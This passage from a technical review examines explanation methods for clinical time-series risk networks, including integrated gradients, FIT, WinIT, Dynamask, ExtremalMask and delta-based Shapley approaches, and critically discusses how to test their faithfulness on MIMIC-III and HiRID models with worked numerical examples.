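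Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi (2026), in *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid*, use similar weights but a much weaker score. Their network reads diagnosis codes for a series of visits instead of hourly measurements. It represents each diagnosis by a fixed vector built from SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms, and training never changes these vectors. The score of diagnosis *d* at visit *t* is the visit's attention weight times the length of that vector:

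$$C_d(t) = \alpha_t\,\lVert e_d \rVert_2$$

Both factors, α and the length of the diagnosis's vector, are positive, so the score does not distinguish a diagnosis that raised the risk from one that lowered it. The formula also leaves out β and the final layers, where the network turns the visits into a risk. Every diagnosis in a visit shares the same α, so their ranking depends only on the lengths of their vectors. If the vector for an old cataract operation has length 10 and the one for septic shock has length 8, the cataract operation ranks higher in every patient who has both at the same visit. Jafari and colleagues built the vectors without any information about who died, so the lengths cannot reflect the danger of a disease.

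They add the scores over visits, divide by the largest and label anything above 0.70 "severe". With the invented lengths above, septic shock and the cataract operation would both be severe. Adding over visits also gives a diagnosis that recurs at every visit a higher total than one that appears once, which probably explains part of their finding that chronic diseases contribute most. They argue that the explanations are faithful because the model itself produces them. The model does produce the attention weights, but the score built from them does not measure how the prediction depends on a diagnosis. Their network's AUROC of 0.82, against 0.73 for the model it extends, is not evidence that the explanations are faithful either.

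### Adding up the cells

Clinicians can't read 1,536 attributions at the bedside, so every practical display adds some of them together. With a complete method such as integrated gradients, the signed attributions for any group of cells add up to that group's contribution to the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference prediction. The attributions have to use the same scale and reference. For example, a lactate total on the logit scale can't be ranked against a heart rate total on the probability scale.

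Opposite effects can cancel out in a signed total. Suppose low blood pressure adds 0.30 to a patient's logit during the first day, and its recovery subtracts 0.28 during the second. The row total is +0.02, so blood pressure is at the bottom of the list although it affected the prediction on both days. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez found that a variable's total over 48 hours could be close to zero although its hourly values were not. Besides the totals, they drew separate bars for each variable's positive and negative contributions.

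Adding absolute values also prevents cancellation, but it adds up noise. A vital sign with 48 cells that alternate between +0.01 and −0.01 has an absolute total of 0.48, so it would rank above a single laboratory result with an attribution of +0.30, although the vital sign had no net effect. Ho and colleagues averaged absolute values over time, which may be why so many steady drug doses reached KernelSHAP's top 50. They also divided each list by its largest value, so the top input always scores 1, whether it moved the risk by 40 points or by 2.

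A simple check is to divide the size of the signed total by the absolute total. A ratio near 1 means that the signed total is enough. In the blood pressure example, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.58, or 0.03, which is so close to zero that the row needs two numbers or a split by time.

The time window over which scores are summarized matters as much as their sign. Ho and colleagues found that drugs and procedures ranked high while a child's risk was rising but low over whole stays, because most children were stable most of the time. An average over 48 hours can therefore hide the three hours that explain a sudden deterioration. Showing only the largest cells can instead hide small effects that add up. Bakumenko and colleagues keep only the top 10% of cells in their heatmap, so a variable that adds 0.02 in each of 48 hours could be left out despite a total of 0.96, while a single cell of 0.30 remains.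 They partly make up for this by also listing the longer stretches of consecutive hours that push the risk up or down.

Some related columns should be grouped before they are ranked. Bakumenko and colleagues add up the scores of the columns for the different levels of one categorical variable. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez note that their network treated a patient's surgical admission as evidence for survival and its non-elective status as evidence for death, although the two inputs describe a single fact about the admission. The same applies to systolic and mean blood pressure.

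With Shapley values, grouping inputs before computing their scores can give a different total from adding the scores afterward. Suppose the risk rises by 0.30 only when systolic pressure, mean pressure and lactate are all abnormal. Each receives 0.10, so the two pressures total 0.20. If the program treats the pressures as one input from the start, blood pressure and lactate receive 0.15 each. Integrated gradients gives the same total either way, because grouping the inputs doesn't change the line from the reference to the patient. Researchers should therefore choose the groups before computing Shapley values and name the groups beside the map.

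## Explaining when and why the risk changed

Suppose two patients each have a predicted risk of death of 40%, but an hour ago one was at 10% and the other at 70%. Attributions computed against the average patient could look alike for both, even though one is getting worse and the other is recovering. To explain why a patient's risk changed, a method has to explain the difference between the earlier prediction and the current one.

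Hospitals can easily confuse why a patient's risk is high with why it changed. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes a system that sends a red alert when a patient's risk of death, or its increase since the previous day, reaches a threshold. The plots that accompany the predictions use Shapley values to explain each day's probability. If the system sent the alert because the risk doubled overnight, age or a chronic illness may still be at the top of the plot, even though neither changed overnight.

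### Comparing the patient with the last ward round

In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) measured the increase from the clinician's last round, which they assumed ends 12 hours after admission. A network then recomputes the risk of death in hospital every two hours until hour 24, when another team takes over. It raises an alert if the risk has grown at least 1.5-fold since the round and reached at least 20%. The explanation should pick out a few of the dozens or hundreds of results that have arrived since the round.

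The simplest approach is to compute attributions in the usual way and keep only those for new results. However, a new result can rank high even if it repeats an earlier value. A heart rate of 120 does not explain a rise in predicted risk if it was already 120 at the round.

The main method, temporal integrated gradients, uses the patient's own record as the reference input, with every result since the doctor's round replaced by the last value known at the round. If a nurse recorded temperatures of 37.2, 37.8, 37.9 and 38.3 °C at noon, 1, 2 and 3 pm, and the doctor left at 1:30, the reference is 37.2, 37.8, 37.8 and 37.8. Integrated gradients then divides the difference in predicted risk between the two records among the results that changed. It averages the network's gradients along a path from the reference to the actual record, which helps when a value has crossed a threshold. The risk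 may hardly respond to small changes around 38.9 °C, but a path that starts at 36.7 °C passes through 38.0 °C, where the network may be much more sensitive.

The reference keeps the time of each measurement and changes only the results. Suppose the risk was 30% at the round and is 50% now, and the model gives 36% now for the record with carried-forward results. The attributions then sum to 14 points, although the risk rose by 20. The other 6 points come from the passage of time and from staff ordering more tests. Leaving those points out of the lactate row is sensible, but a display should list them separately, or the explanation will seem to cover the whole rise.

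Hardt and colleagues also tried a much simpler rule. Their explanation network reads one result per step, so they credited each result with the change in risk at that step. These credits add up exactly to the rise in risk, but they are noisy. To reduce the noise, they penalized jumps between consecutive risks during training. The penalty also lowered the predicted risks, so making the model easier to explain changed its predictions. If the network responds late to a result, the rule wrongly credits a later one.

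#### What the raters accepted

To compare methods, an intensive care doctor and two medical students rated 40 alerts from MIMIC-III. They saw the chart up to hour 12 and judged whether each new result indicated that the patient had deteriorated. Each method supplied its three highest-ranked results. A separate test used acute kidney injury, whose label depends on creatinine and urine output, so an explanation counted as correct if its top result was a recent value of either.

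| Method | Explains a network? | Mortality alerts: share of top three that raters accepted | Kidney injury: share of top results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrated gradients | yes | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Odds ratio of each new value | no | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Change in odds ratio since the round | no | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Change in Rothman index since the round | no | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Change in risk at each step, smoothed | yes | 0.40 | 0.47 |
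| Attention weights, new results only | yes | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Gradients, new results only | yes | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Random new results | no | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The odds ratio and the Rothman index link a value to risk across all patients without using a network. The raters still accepted choices based on these statistics almost as often as those of the best method, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.68. The ratings therefore measure how plausible an explanation seems. Hardt and colleagues also used one network to raise the alerts and different ones to explain them, and they acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts.

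The kidney test is closer to a test of faithfulness, because the definition of the label determines the right answer. But the best method ranked a different lab test first in 45 of 100 cases. Some of those explanations may still be correct, because the network may have learned to detect kidney injury from other results.

The carried-forward reference can help pick out changes from a patient's own earlier values. In one patient with presumed sepsis, the predicted risk rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. The change in odds ratio selected a temperature of 39.3 °C, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. All three had been abnormal or unchanged before the round, and the oxygen level probably stood in for mechanical ventilation. Temporal integrated gradients selected low urine output, a diastolic pressure that had fallen from 72 to 55 and a mean pressure that had fallen from 95 to 74. Neither pressure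 would normally call for emergency action, but both were large drops for this patient, and the raters accepted all three of these findings.

### FIT: how much of the shift one variable explains

FIT (Feature Importance in Time), which Tonekaboni and colleagues designed for networks that predict at every step, compares each hour with the one before. Its score for a variable, or for a set of variables *S*, at hour *t* has two terms:

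$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_t^{S}\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the risk with the full record up to hour *t*, $p_{t-1}$ is the risk an hour earlier, and $p_t^S$ is the risk when only *S* is known at hour *t* and everything else at that hour is unknown. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the two outcomes of death and survival it is

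$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The score is in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Its first term measures how much the prediction shifted, and its second measures how much of that shift remains unexplained once *S* is known.

Suppose the predicted risk of death rises from 10% to 40% between hours 19 and 20. The network predicts a 35% risk if lactate is the only variable observed at hour 20, and 12% if heart rate is the only one.

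| Known at hour 20 | Risk | KL divergence from the full prediction (nats) | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.10 | 0.311 | 0 |
| Heart rate only | 0.12 | 0.252 | 0.06 |
| Lactate only | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.31 |
| Everything | 0.40 | 0 | 0.31 |

Lactate's score is almost as large as the whole 0.311-nat shift, and heart rate's is about a fifth of it. The two scores add up to more than the shift, so they aren't shares of it.

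To compute the 35%, FIT needs values for the variables it treats as unknown. Tonekaboni and colleagues train a second recurrent network, the generator, on the same patients without their outcomes. From the record up to hour 19, it predicts each variable's average at hour 20 and how the variables vary together. The program then fixes lactate at its measured value, draws values for the other variables that are plausible given that lactate, runs the mortality network on each draw and averages the risks. For example, the generator might predict a standardised lactate of +0.5 and heart rate of +0.2, with equal spread and a correlation of 0.4. A measured lactate of +2.5 would then raise the expected heart rate to 0.2 + 0.4 × (2.5 − 0.5) = +1.0.

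FIT therefore shares a weakness with conditional Shapley values. It would assign importance to a sudden rise in creatinine even for the model that uses only urea nitrogen.

The method can score several variables together, which is useful because a network may respond only when heart rate rises while blood pressure falls. In that case, neither reading alone explains much of the shift in predicted risk, but the two together explain all of it.

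#### Where FIT goes wrong

A positive score means the variable helps explain the shift, whether the risk rose or fell. A reassuring result scores positive when the risk falls and negative when it rises. If heart rate alone had given 5% in the example, its score would have been −0.24.

When the risk stays the same, the first term is zero and no score can be positive. For example, if lactate alone would have raised a steady 30% risk to 45%, and blood pressure alone would have lowered it to 18%, their scores are −0.05 and −0.04. The map does not show that two large effects cancelled out.

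Slow deterioration produces very small measured shifts. If the risk climbs from 10% to 40% in ten equal hourly steps, the shifts sum to 0.027 nats, less than a tenth of the 0.311 nats for the same rise in one step. Lactate could fully explain every step and still rank below a variable that caused one brief spike. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that trends require extending the method with longer time bins and a generator that predicts several steps ahead.

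FIT also scores an observation only at the moment it arrives. A GRU's memory can keep moving towards a new level for hours after a single result, so the risk may rise from 20% to 25% in an hour when every measurement exactly matches the generator's prediction. The measured value of any one variable is then enough to reproduce the 25%, because the generator fills in the others correctly. FIT therefore gives every variable the full score of 0.007, although none of that hour's measurements caused the rise.

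### Signed explanations of a change

More recent methods show whether each variable raised or lowered the risk. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) adapts Shapley values to the change between consecutive predictions, giving each variable a size and a sign quickly enough for live monitoring. Applied to the two-variable example, with the hour-19 risk of 10% as the starting point, this idea gives lactate 25 points if it arrives first and 28 if it arrives after heart rate, an average of 26.5. Heart rate receives an average of 3.5, so the two sum to the 30-point rise. For the patient whose risk stayed at 30%, lactate receives +13.5 points and blood pressure −13.5, whereas FIT gave both small negative numbers.

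In *Delta-XAI*, a companion project, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) used a wrapper function to adapt 14 existing attribution methods to explain changes in predictions. Such a wrapper can define a new output, the current risk minus the previous risk, and apply the method to that. With integrated gradients and a fixed reference, the result is the later attribution map minus the earlier one. If lactate contributed 12 points to the risk at hour 19 and 25 at hour 20, the method attributes 13 points of the change to lactate.

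Subtracting one hour's attributions from the next does not guarantee that constant inputs drop out. Age might contribute 8 percentage points at hour 19 and 10 at hour 20, because the same evidence moves the probability further when the risk is nearer 50%. Explaining the logit instead of the probability removes that effect in a linear model, but a GRU's gates can still make age matter more when lactate rises. The 2-point difference then accurately reflects an interaction, though a clinician will wonder how age explains a change in risk over the last hour. *Delta-XAI* also introduces SWING, a method that aims to capture temporal dependencies and avoid unrealistic inputs.

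### WinIT: effects that arrive late

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, showed that FIT performs poorly when an input affects the label after a delay. They used artificial data with three series. In one version, the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of the series, and in the other it changes two steps after that spike. They scored each method by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if the method ranks the responsible cell above all others and close to 0 if it does no better than chance.

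| Method | Immediate effect | Effect two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |

WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) scores an observation by its effect on the predictions that follow. Hiding a single observation is not enough, because the next hour's lactate, for example, is usually almost the same, so WinIT compares two deletions. Suppose a high lactate arrives at hour 6 and the risk at hour 10 is 40%. If the program hides lactate from hour 6 to hour 10 and a generator fills the gap using earlier hours, the risk falls to 22%. If it hides only hours 7 to 10, the generator can continue the high value from hour 6, and the risk is 38%. The first deletion lowers the risk by 18 points and the second by 2, so the hour 6 result scores the difference, 16 points. The published score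 counts both death and survival, which doubles it. The program then averages these scores over a window, usually the ten predictions from hour 6 to hour 15.

FIT and WinIT score overlapping measurements differently. If a network relies equally on systolic and mean blood pressure, FIT gives each nearly full credit because it hides all the other variables and infers them from the one it keeps. WinIT gives each about half because it hides one pressure and fills it in from past data while the other keeps its true value.

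WinIT takes absolute differences, which remove the direction of the effect, and it misses any influence that lasts beyond its window. In the delayed data, its performance levelled off once the window covered the two-step delay. Nobody knows the equivalent delay for a mortality network, though Leung and colleagues found that a wide range of windows gave similar results on MIMIC-III.

### Masks that learn which cells matter

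Crabbé and van der Schaar approach timing from the whole record instead of one cell at a time. Their method, Dynamask, gives each cell a value *m* between 0 (hide it) and 1 (keep it), and adjusts all the values together. Hidden cells fade towards an average $\mu$ of the same variable at nearby hours:

$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

The program searches for the mask that minimises

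$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} + \lambda_a \big\lVert \text{sort}(M) - r_a \big\rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,i} \lvert m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}\rvert$$

The first part measures how far the prediction on the altered record is from the original. The second is a size penalty. The user chooses a share *a* of cells to keep, and the program sorts the mask values and sums their squared differences from a list $r_a$, in which that share of entries are ones and the rest are zeros. With four cells and a share of 25%, the list is 0, 0, 0, 1, so mask values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 incur a penalty of 0.15. The weight $\lambda_a$ grows a thousandfold during a typical search, so the program first finds the cells that matter and then pushes every value towards 0 or 1.

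The third part is a smoothness penalty, which grows each time the mask switches on or off. A row of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a penalty of 4, while 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 has a penalty of 2. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe it as a way to express a prior belief or a user's preference. A smooth map produced with this penalty is therefore not evidence that the network uses the data smoothly.

For the MIMIC-III network, Crabbé and van der Schaar switched off the smoothness penalty and fixed the share of marked cells at 10%, about 149 of 1,488. They also reversed the search, so that it looked for the cells whose replacement shifts the prediction most. With a fixed share, every patient gets about 149 marked cells, whether the risk depends on 5 cells or 500. Repeating the search with different shares and keeping the smallest one that preserves the prediction would avoid this. They call the result an extremal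 mask.

The averaging window in this experiment was 48 hours, so hiding a cell moved its value toward the patient's own average over the whole record. Hiding a constant value, such as age or a lactate that stays at 4.0 mmol/L for two days, therefore changes nothing, and prediction error cannot raise its mask value, however strongly the network relies on it. Dynamask's maps for these patients can show departures from a patient's own average but not a danger that stays constant.

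Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, objects to fixed averages for a related reason. If a series has a regular spike, replacing one spike with a local average creates an unusual record, and the method may wrongly conclude that the spike was important. Enguehard's method, often called ExtremalMask, trains a small GRU to produce the replacement values along with the mask:

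$$\lambda_1 \lVert M \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert \mathrm{NN}(x) \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{error}}$$

Here NN(*x*) is the record of replacement values. Without the middle term, the GRU could copy the patient's record, the mask could hide everything, and the error would be zero. That term pulls the replacements towards zero, which is the average patient's value when the data are standardised. Enguehard drops the smoothness penalty and the fixed share.

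On artificial data where the important cells are known, Enguehard reports a precision score of 0.885 and a recall score of 0.781, against 0.711 and 0.763 for Dynamask. But Crabbé and van der Schaar reported 0.88 and 0.70 for Dynamask on their version of the same experiment. With their figure, the gain in precision almost disappears, so a method's settings may matter as much as its design.

*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) argues that learned replacements can still be unrealistic or fail to represent a real alternative to the patient's record. Its method trains the replacements to resemble contrasting records in the data. None of these masks shows whether a marked cell raised or lowered the risk.

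### Why the last hours dominate

Crabbé and van der Schaar observed on individual maps that Dynamask tends to highlight late hours, and they illustrate this with four patients. A clinician can safely concentrate on the last hours if the reason is physiology, but if the reason is the network's limited memory, the network may be missing something that happened the day before.

The replacement rule is probably not the cause. If lactate rises steadily from 1 to 5 mmol/L, the patient's average is 3, and replacing either the first or the last value with that average changes it by 2. Gradient methods are a more likely cause, because the risk can become less sensitive to an input with every hour that passes. In the simplified linear network that Hardt and colleagues analysed, the sensitivity can also grow. If it grew by 5% an hour, the risk would be 3.2 times as sensitive to an input from 24 hours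 ago as to a current one. Dynamask also adjusts its mask by following gradients back through the network's memory, so the signal for early cells may be too weak for them to stand out.

Leung and colleagues compared methods on a similar GRU. Integrated gradients concentrated on recent hours, probably because of vanishing gradients, while Dynamask and WinIT selected cells more evenly across the hours. These results are only loosely comparable with the four maps, which they seem to contradict. Leung and colleagues counted all the cells removed in a deletion test, including those in the hours after each chosen cell. WinIT also scores a cell by its effect on the next ten predictions, so a cell at hour 3 can score highly because it affects the risk at hour 8, even if it has no effect on the risk at hour 48.

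Two experiments would help separate the causes. Researchers can replace the first 24 hours of a patient's record with another patient's and measure how much the final risk changes. If it barely changes, the network makes little use of the early hours, and a map that leaves them empty is faithful. Researchers can also give a second model the highest and lowest value of each variable from the first day as extra inputs. If this model predicts deaths better than the GRU, the early hours held useful information that the GRU had lost. If it doesn't, recent measurements probably contain most of what matters.

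### Maps five minutes apart

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, ran 14 attribution methods on a model using HiRID, a collection of intensive care records from Bern University Hospital. Every five minutes, the model predicts whether a patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. Failure means a lactate above 2 mmol/L together with either a mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with drugs that support the circulation. A seven-day record has 2,016 time steps and 231 variables, or 465,696 cells. Most of the methods produce a separate attribution for every cell at each prediction, which comes to about 939 million attributions for one patient and one outcome.

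They examined two patients who had complete seven-day records and more than one period of circulatory failure, and compared each patient's maps at two consecutive steps during a failure. The gradient, Shapley and deletion methods gave markedly different maps five minutes apart. The gradient and Shapley methods also put the most weight on the current step and left earlier hours nearly empty, so their maps showed little of what had led up to the failure. Some deletion methods assigned scores to measurements taken after the prediction they were explaining.

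Yadav and Subbian built their model so that later measurements cannot affect earlier predictions. The correct score for a later measurement is therefore zero, and any other value comes from the method or the software. An occlusion window that hides several steps at once could cause a nonzero score by giving the same score to steps before and after the prediction.

Among the methods designed for time series, FIT gave scores that jumped from step to step, and temporal integrated gradients put most of its weight on one or two variables, at a nearly uniform level. RETAIN showed strong attributions mainly after the failure had begun. It is also a prediction model itself, so its attention weights cannot explain a different network. Dynamask and ExtremalMask gave smoother maps with higher values shortly before the failures, and Yadav and Subbian recommend masks of this kind.

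The evidence for that recommendation is thin. It rests on two patients and visual inspection, without a test of faithfulness. The model was a transformer, so the instability may differ in a GRU. The description also suggests that the chosen steps fell within periods of failure, when the task no longer requires a prediction. A network may behave erratically in those periods because it was not trained for them.

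Smoothness is also a doubtful standard, because a lactate result can arrive within five minutes and change the risk, and a faithful map should then change too. A better check compares the change in the map with the change in the logit. If the logit moves by 0.02 while the rank correlation between the two maps is 0.2, the method is probably unstable. Researchers should also run the method twice on the same step, since GradientSHAP draws its references at random and two runs may differ as much as two neighbouring steps.

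The masks can also depend on later data. Dynamask's error term adds up the errors at every time step that has a prediction, so a cell from before the failure may be marked because of predictions made during it. Dynamask's usual averages and ExtremalMask's GRU also use later measurements to replace earlier ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar offer a version that averages only past values, and Enguehard tested a GRU that reads only forwards. Finding out what a clinician could have learned at hour 10 requires one of these versions and a record cut off at hour 10.

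Short memory can't be the only reason the explanation maps highlight recent hours and leave the early ones empty. A transformer can use any earlier step directly and has no memory that fades, yet its maps showed the same pattern.

A monitor that updates every few minutes also needs a rule for when to compute a new explanation. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (2026) studies this problem for computers in data centres, under a limit on computation per time step, and separates new explanations from stored information about an earlier event. An intensive care display would need the same distinction. If the risk updates at 14:00 but the list of reasons dates from 13:00, the display should show both times.

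### From single cells to stretches of time

Clinicians usually describe deterioration as an episode, such as a lactate that rose through the night, but scoring each variable at each hour breaks the episode into pieces. *DynSurvX* (2026), which explains survival predictions that change over time, computes Shapley values first for a variable's whole trajectory, to measure its importance, and then for intervals within the trajectory, to show when it mattered. For a 48-hour record with 28 changing variables, six-hour intervals would give 224 scores instead of 1,344 hourly ones. A slow rise that FIT splits into ten negligible steps could then appear as one or two substantial intervals. However, the choice of boundaries matters, because a fall in blood pressure that straddles two intervals may look half as important in each.

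*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) makes the more radical objection that a temporal model's reasoning lies in how a value at one time influences other variables later, which a single number per cell cannot express. It proposes judging explanations by whether they recover a network of such dependencies, and shows that standard attribution methods, including those adapted to time series, fail this test by construction. For example, a GRU may respond strongly to a lactate of 4.0 only because blood pressure fell three hours earlier. An attribution map can give both cells high values, but it could look the same if each had acted alone. A clinician deciding whether to worry about the next high lactate would need to know whether its effect depends on an earlier fall in blood pressure.

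## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Two attribution methods can give very different maps for the same prediction, and a clinician can't tell by looking which one describes the network. Researchers can test the methods by experimenting on the network, although a method can pass any one test and still be wrong. A sensible first test uses artificial data in which the important inputs are known, since a method that fails there is unlikely to do better on patients. Researchers can then scramble the network's weights to see whether the map changes, delete entries from real records to see whether the prediction changes, and retrain the network to see whether the explanation stays the same.

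### Data with known answers

The simplest test needs no trained network. Crabbé and van der Schaar wrote a function that takes a record of 50 hours and 50 variables, adds up the squares of a few chosen cells and ignores the rest. All five methods they tried ranked the chosen cells highest, with precision scores of 0.99 or 1.00. A method that fails this test has a fault in its design or its software.

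Their recall scores differed far more, with 0.58 for Dynamask and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others when only a few variables mattered. This gap is weaker evidence against the other methods than it looks, because the score favours a mask that pushes every value towards 0 or 1 over methods that correctly report unequal contributions. A chosen cell with a value of 3 adds 9 to the output and one with a value of 0.5 adds 0.25, and integrated gradients with a zero reference assigns exactly those amounts. But the answer key marks both cells as equally important. The score averages recall over every cut-off from 0 to the largest attribution, so the smaller cell counts as found only at cut-offs below about 3% of the largest attribution.

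The next step is to train a network on artificial data. Tonekaboni and colleagues used spike data like those of Leung and colleagues, with three series of 80 steps and a label that changes at the first spike in one of them. Their recurrent network learned this almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), so exactly one of the 240 input cells was responsible for the change. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each record, scored an AUROC of 0.926 for finding that cell, but its area under the precision–recall curve was only 0.010. At that AUROC, the responsible cell could rank about 19th out of 240 and would then be missing from a list of the ten main reasons. Gradient methods marked every spike in the right series, although only the first one changed the label.

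Which method scores best can also depend on which inputs the test counts as important. In a dataset used in several papers, a hidden state determines which of two variables sets the label. Tonekaboni and colleagues counted inputs as important only when the state switched, and FIT scored an AUROC of 0.798 against 0.565 for integrated gradients. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a modified version of the data and counted the relevant variable as important at every step. Integrated gradients then scored 0.91, and FIT no more than 0.85. FIT scores changes in the prediction and integrated gradients scores its level, so each did better under the definition of importance that matched what it measures.

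#### When the network ignores the rule

Jang and colleagues raise a more basic objection: a network may not use the rule that generated the data. The hidden-state data show how this can happen. In one state the label depends on a variable that averages 1.6, and in the other on a different variable that averages −1.5. The network isn't given the state, but it can guess it from both variables because their averages change with the state. Knowing the state helps with prediction, since the label is 1 about 80% of the time in one state and 20% in the other. A network that relies on both variables at every step will therefore predict well, and a faithful map will credit both, but one of them will be counted as a mistake when the map is scored against the answer key.

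The same thing could easily happen with patient data. If a researcher generates artificial death labels from creatinine, and urea nitrogen rises and falls with it, the network may learn to use urea nitrogen instead. A map that correctly credits urea nitrogen then fails the test, and one that wrongly credits creatinine passes.

Before testing an explanation, researchers can check whether the key describes the network by changing the cells that the key marks as irrelevant. If the network's output changes, the key describes the data but not the network. On another artificial dataset, Jang and colleagues found that ExtremalMask and a related mask method matched the key best, but removing the cells these methods chose changed the network's predictions less than removing the cells TIMING chose.

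Ismail and colleagues, who had shown in 2019 how early inputs fade from an LSTM's saliency maps, published the first large benchmark of this kind in 2020. They placed informative blocks in artificial time series and found that common attribution methods often failed to identify which variables mattered at which time. They proposed scoring each time step first, then the variables within it. Crabbé and van der Schaar took the benchmark as evidence that attribution methods suit recurrent networks poorly when they treat the hours as separate inputs and ignore their order. Most later tests on time series are based on this benchmark.

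A few tests on real records also have known answers. A researcher can add a column of random numbers and fix its weights at zero, and any method that gives the column credit is noisy or faulty. In a network that reads only forwards, measurements taken after a prediction should also receive zero credit for it, but several of the deletion methods that Yadav and Subbian examined gave them some.

### Randomising the weights

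An attribution map should depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for image networks in which they replaced the trained weights with random ones, step by step, and recomputed the map. If the map stays the same, it reflects the input or the method rather than the network.

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran this test on FIT. As they randomised more of the model's weights, the rank correlation between the new attributions and the original ones fell, so FIT passed. Crabbé and van der Schaar did not run such a test on Dynamask, and suggested developing better versions of the test for time series as future work.

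An explanation score can fail to reflect the model because of how it is calculated. Jafari and colleagues calculated their scores from attention weights and left out the network's final layers, so randomising those layers would change every predicted risk without changing any of the scores.

In intensive care records, filled cells can make a good explanation method appear to fail a weight-randomisation test. Suppose integrated gradients with an average reference gives half the cells an attribution of zero because they are mean-filled, and randomising the weights completely shuffles the order of the other half. If the researcher ranks cells by the size of their attributions, the filled cells tie for last place in both maps, and the rank correlation is still about 0.86. The researcher should therefore compute the correlation only over cells that differ from the reference.

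Extreme values cause a milder version of the same problem. A potassium result four standard deviations above average is so far from the reference that integrated gradients will tend to rank it high even with random weights. The correlation may then stay well above zero even though the method does respond to the network.

Passing proves little on its own. A program that printed random numbers would pass easily, because its map would change every time.

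### Deleting cells from real records

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real patient, so researchers test a map indirectly. They set the input cells with the highest attributions to a neutral value, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. The change should be large if the network relied on those cells. Sarpong and Commey call this measure comprehensiveness and distinguish it from sufficiency, which measures how much the prediction changes when only the top cells remain.

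Researchers who test an explanation by deleting input cells must choose how many to delete, what to replace them with, which patients to include and how to measure the change. On the MIMIC-III mortality task, different choices have led to opposite conclusions about which explanation method is best.

In 2020, Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced each of a patient's 50 highest-ranked cells with the previous measurement. They included only patients whose predicted risk changed by more than 0.85. The network's AUROC fell by 0.133 with FIT's ranking and by 0.056 with integrated gradients' ranking. In 2025, Jang and colleagues tested a similar GRU on the same task. They replaced 50 cells with zeros, one after another, and added up how far the prediction moved. FIT scored 0.015, integrated gradients 0.342 and TIMING 0.366.

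FIT's lead was already uneven in the 2020 results. When Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the cells above the 95th percentile of each method's scores, FIT's lead over integrated gradients shrank, with performance falling by 0.046 for FIT and 0.036 for integrated gradients. On their second network, which predicts ventilation and vasopressor treatment, removing 50 cells lowered performance less with FIT (0.050) than with integrated gradients (0.068) or GradientSHAP (0.072).

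#### Effects that cancel

Jang and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to removing many cells at once. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 40%, and four inputs change it by +20, −20, +5 and +5 percentage points in a model that adds up their effects. A perfect ranking by effect size puts the two 20-point inputs first. But removing both leaves the risk at 40% because their effects cancel out, while removing the two weakest inputs lowers it to 30%.

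| Inputs removed | Change when removed together | Changes added up one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| +0.20 and −0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| +0.05 and +0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The usual test therefore prefers the worse ranking. Adding up the changes one at a time restores the right order, and this is the idea of cumulative prediction difference (CPD):

$$\text{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\rVert_1$$

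Here $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the record after the program removes the *k* cells with the largest attributions, and *F* gives the probabilities of both death and survival. Each change counts twice, since one probability falls as the other rises, so the scores in the example are 0.80 and 0.20. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the same sum, but the program removes the cells with the smallest attributions first, and a lower value is better.

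An experiment on the MIMIC-III network shows how much cancelling can matter. Jang and colleagues ranked cells by the same integrated-gradients attributions in two ways, by size and by signed value, and removed the top 10%. With the ranking by size, 97.4% of patients kept their predicted outcome. With the signed ranking, which removes only cells that push towards that outcome, 85.5% did, a better result than ExtremalMask's 93.0%. On CPD, the ranking by size did better, with 0.342 against 0.248.

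The share of predictions that stay the same is an insensitive measure for a mortality network. Most patients have a low predicted risk, and their predicted outcome changes only if that risk rises above 50%. The measure would miss a rise from 3% to 30%, which would matter a good deal clinically.

Another drawback of measuring the fall in AUROC is that it depends on who died. If the network wrongly treats a low temperature as reassuring, for example, deleting that value can improve its ranking of patients, and a method that correctly identified the value as influential then scores worse. Jang and colleagues argue for measuring the change in the prediction instead, which is better for testing what the model uses.

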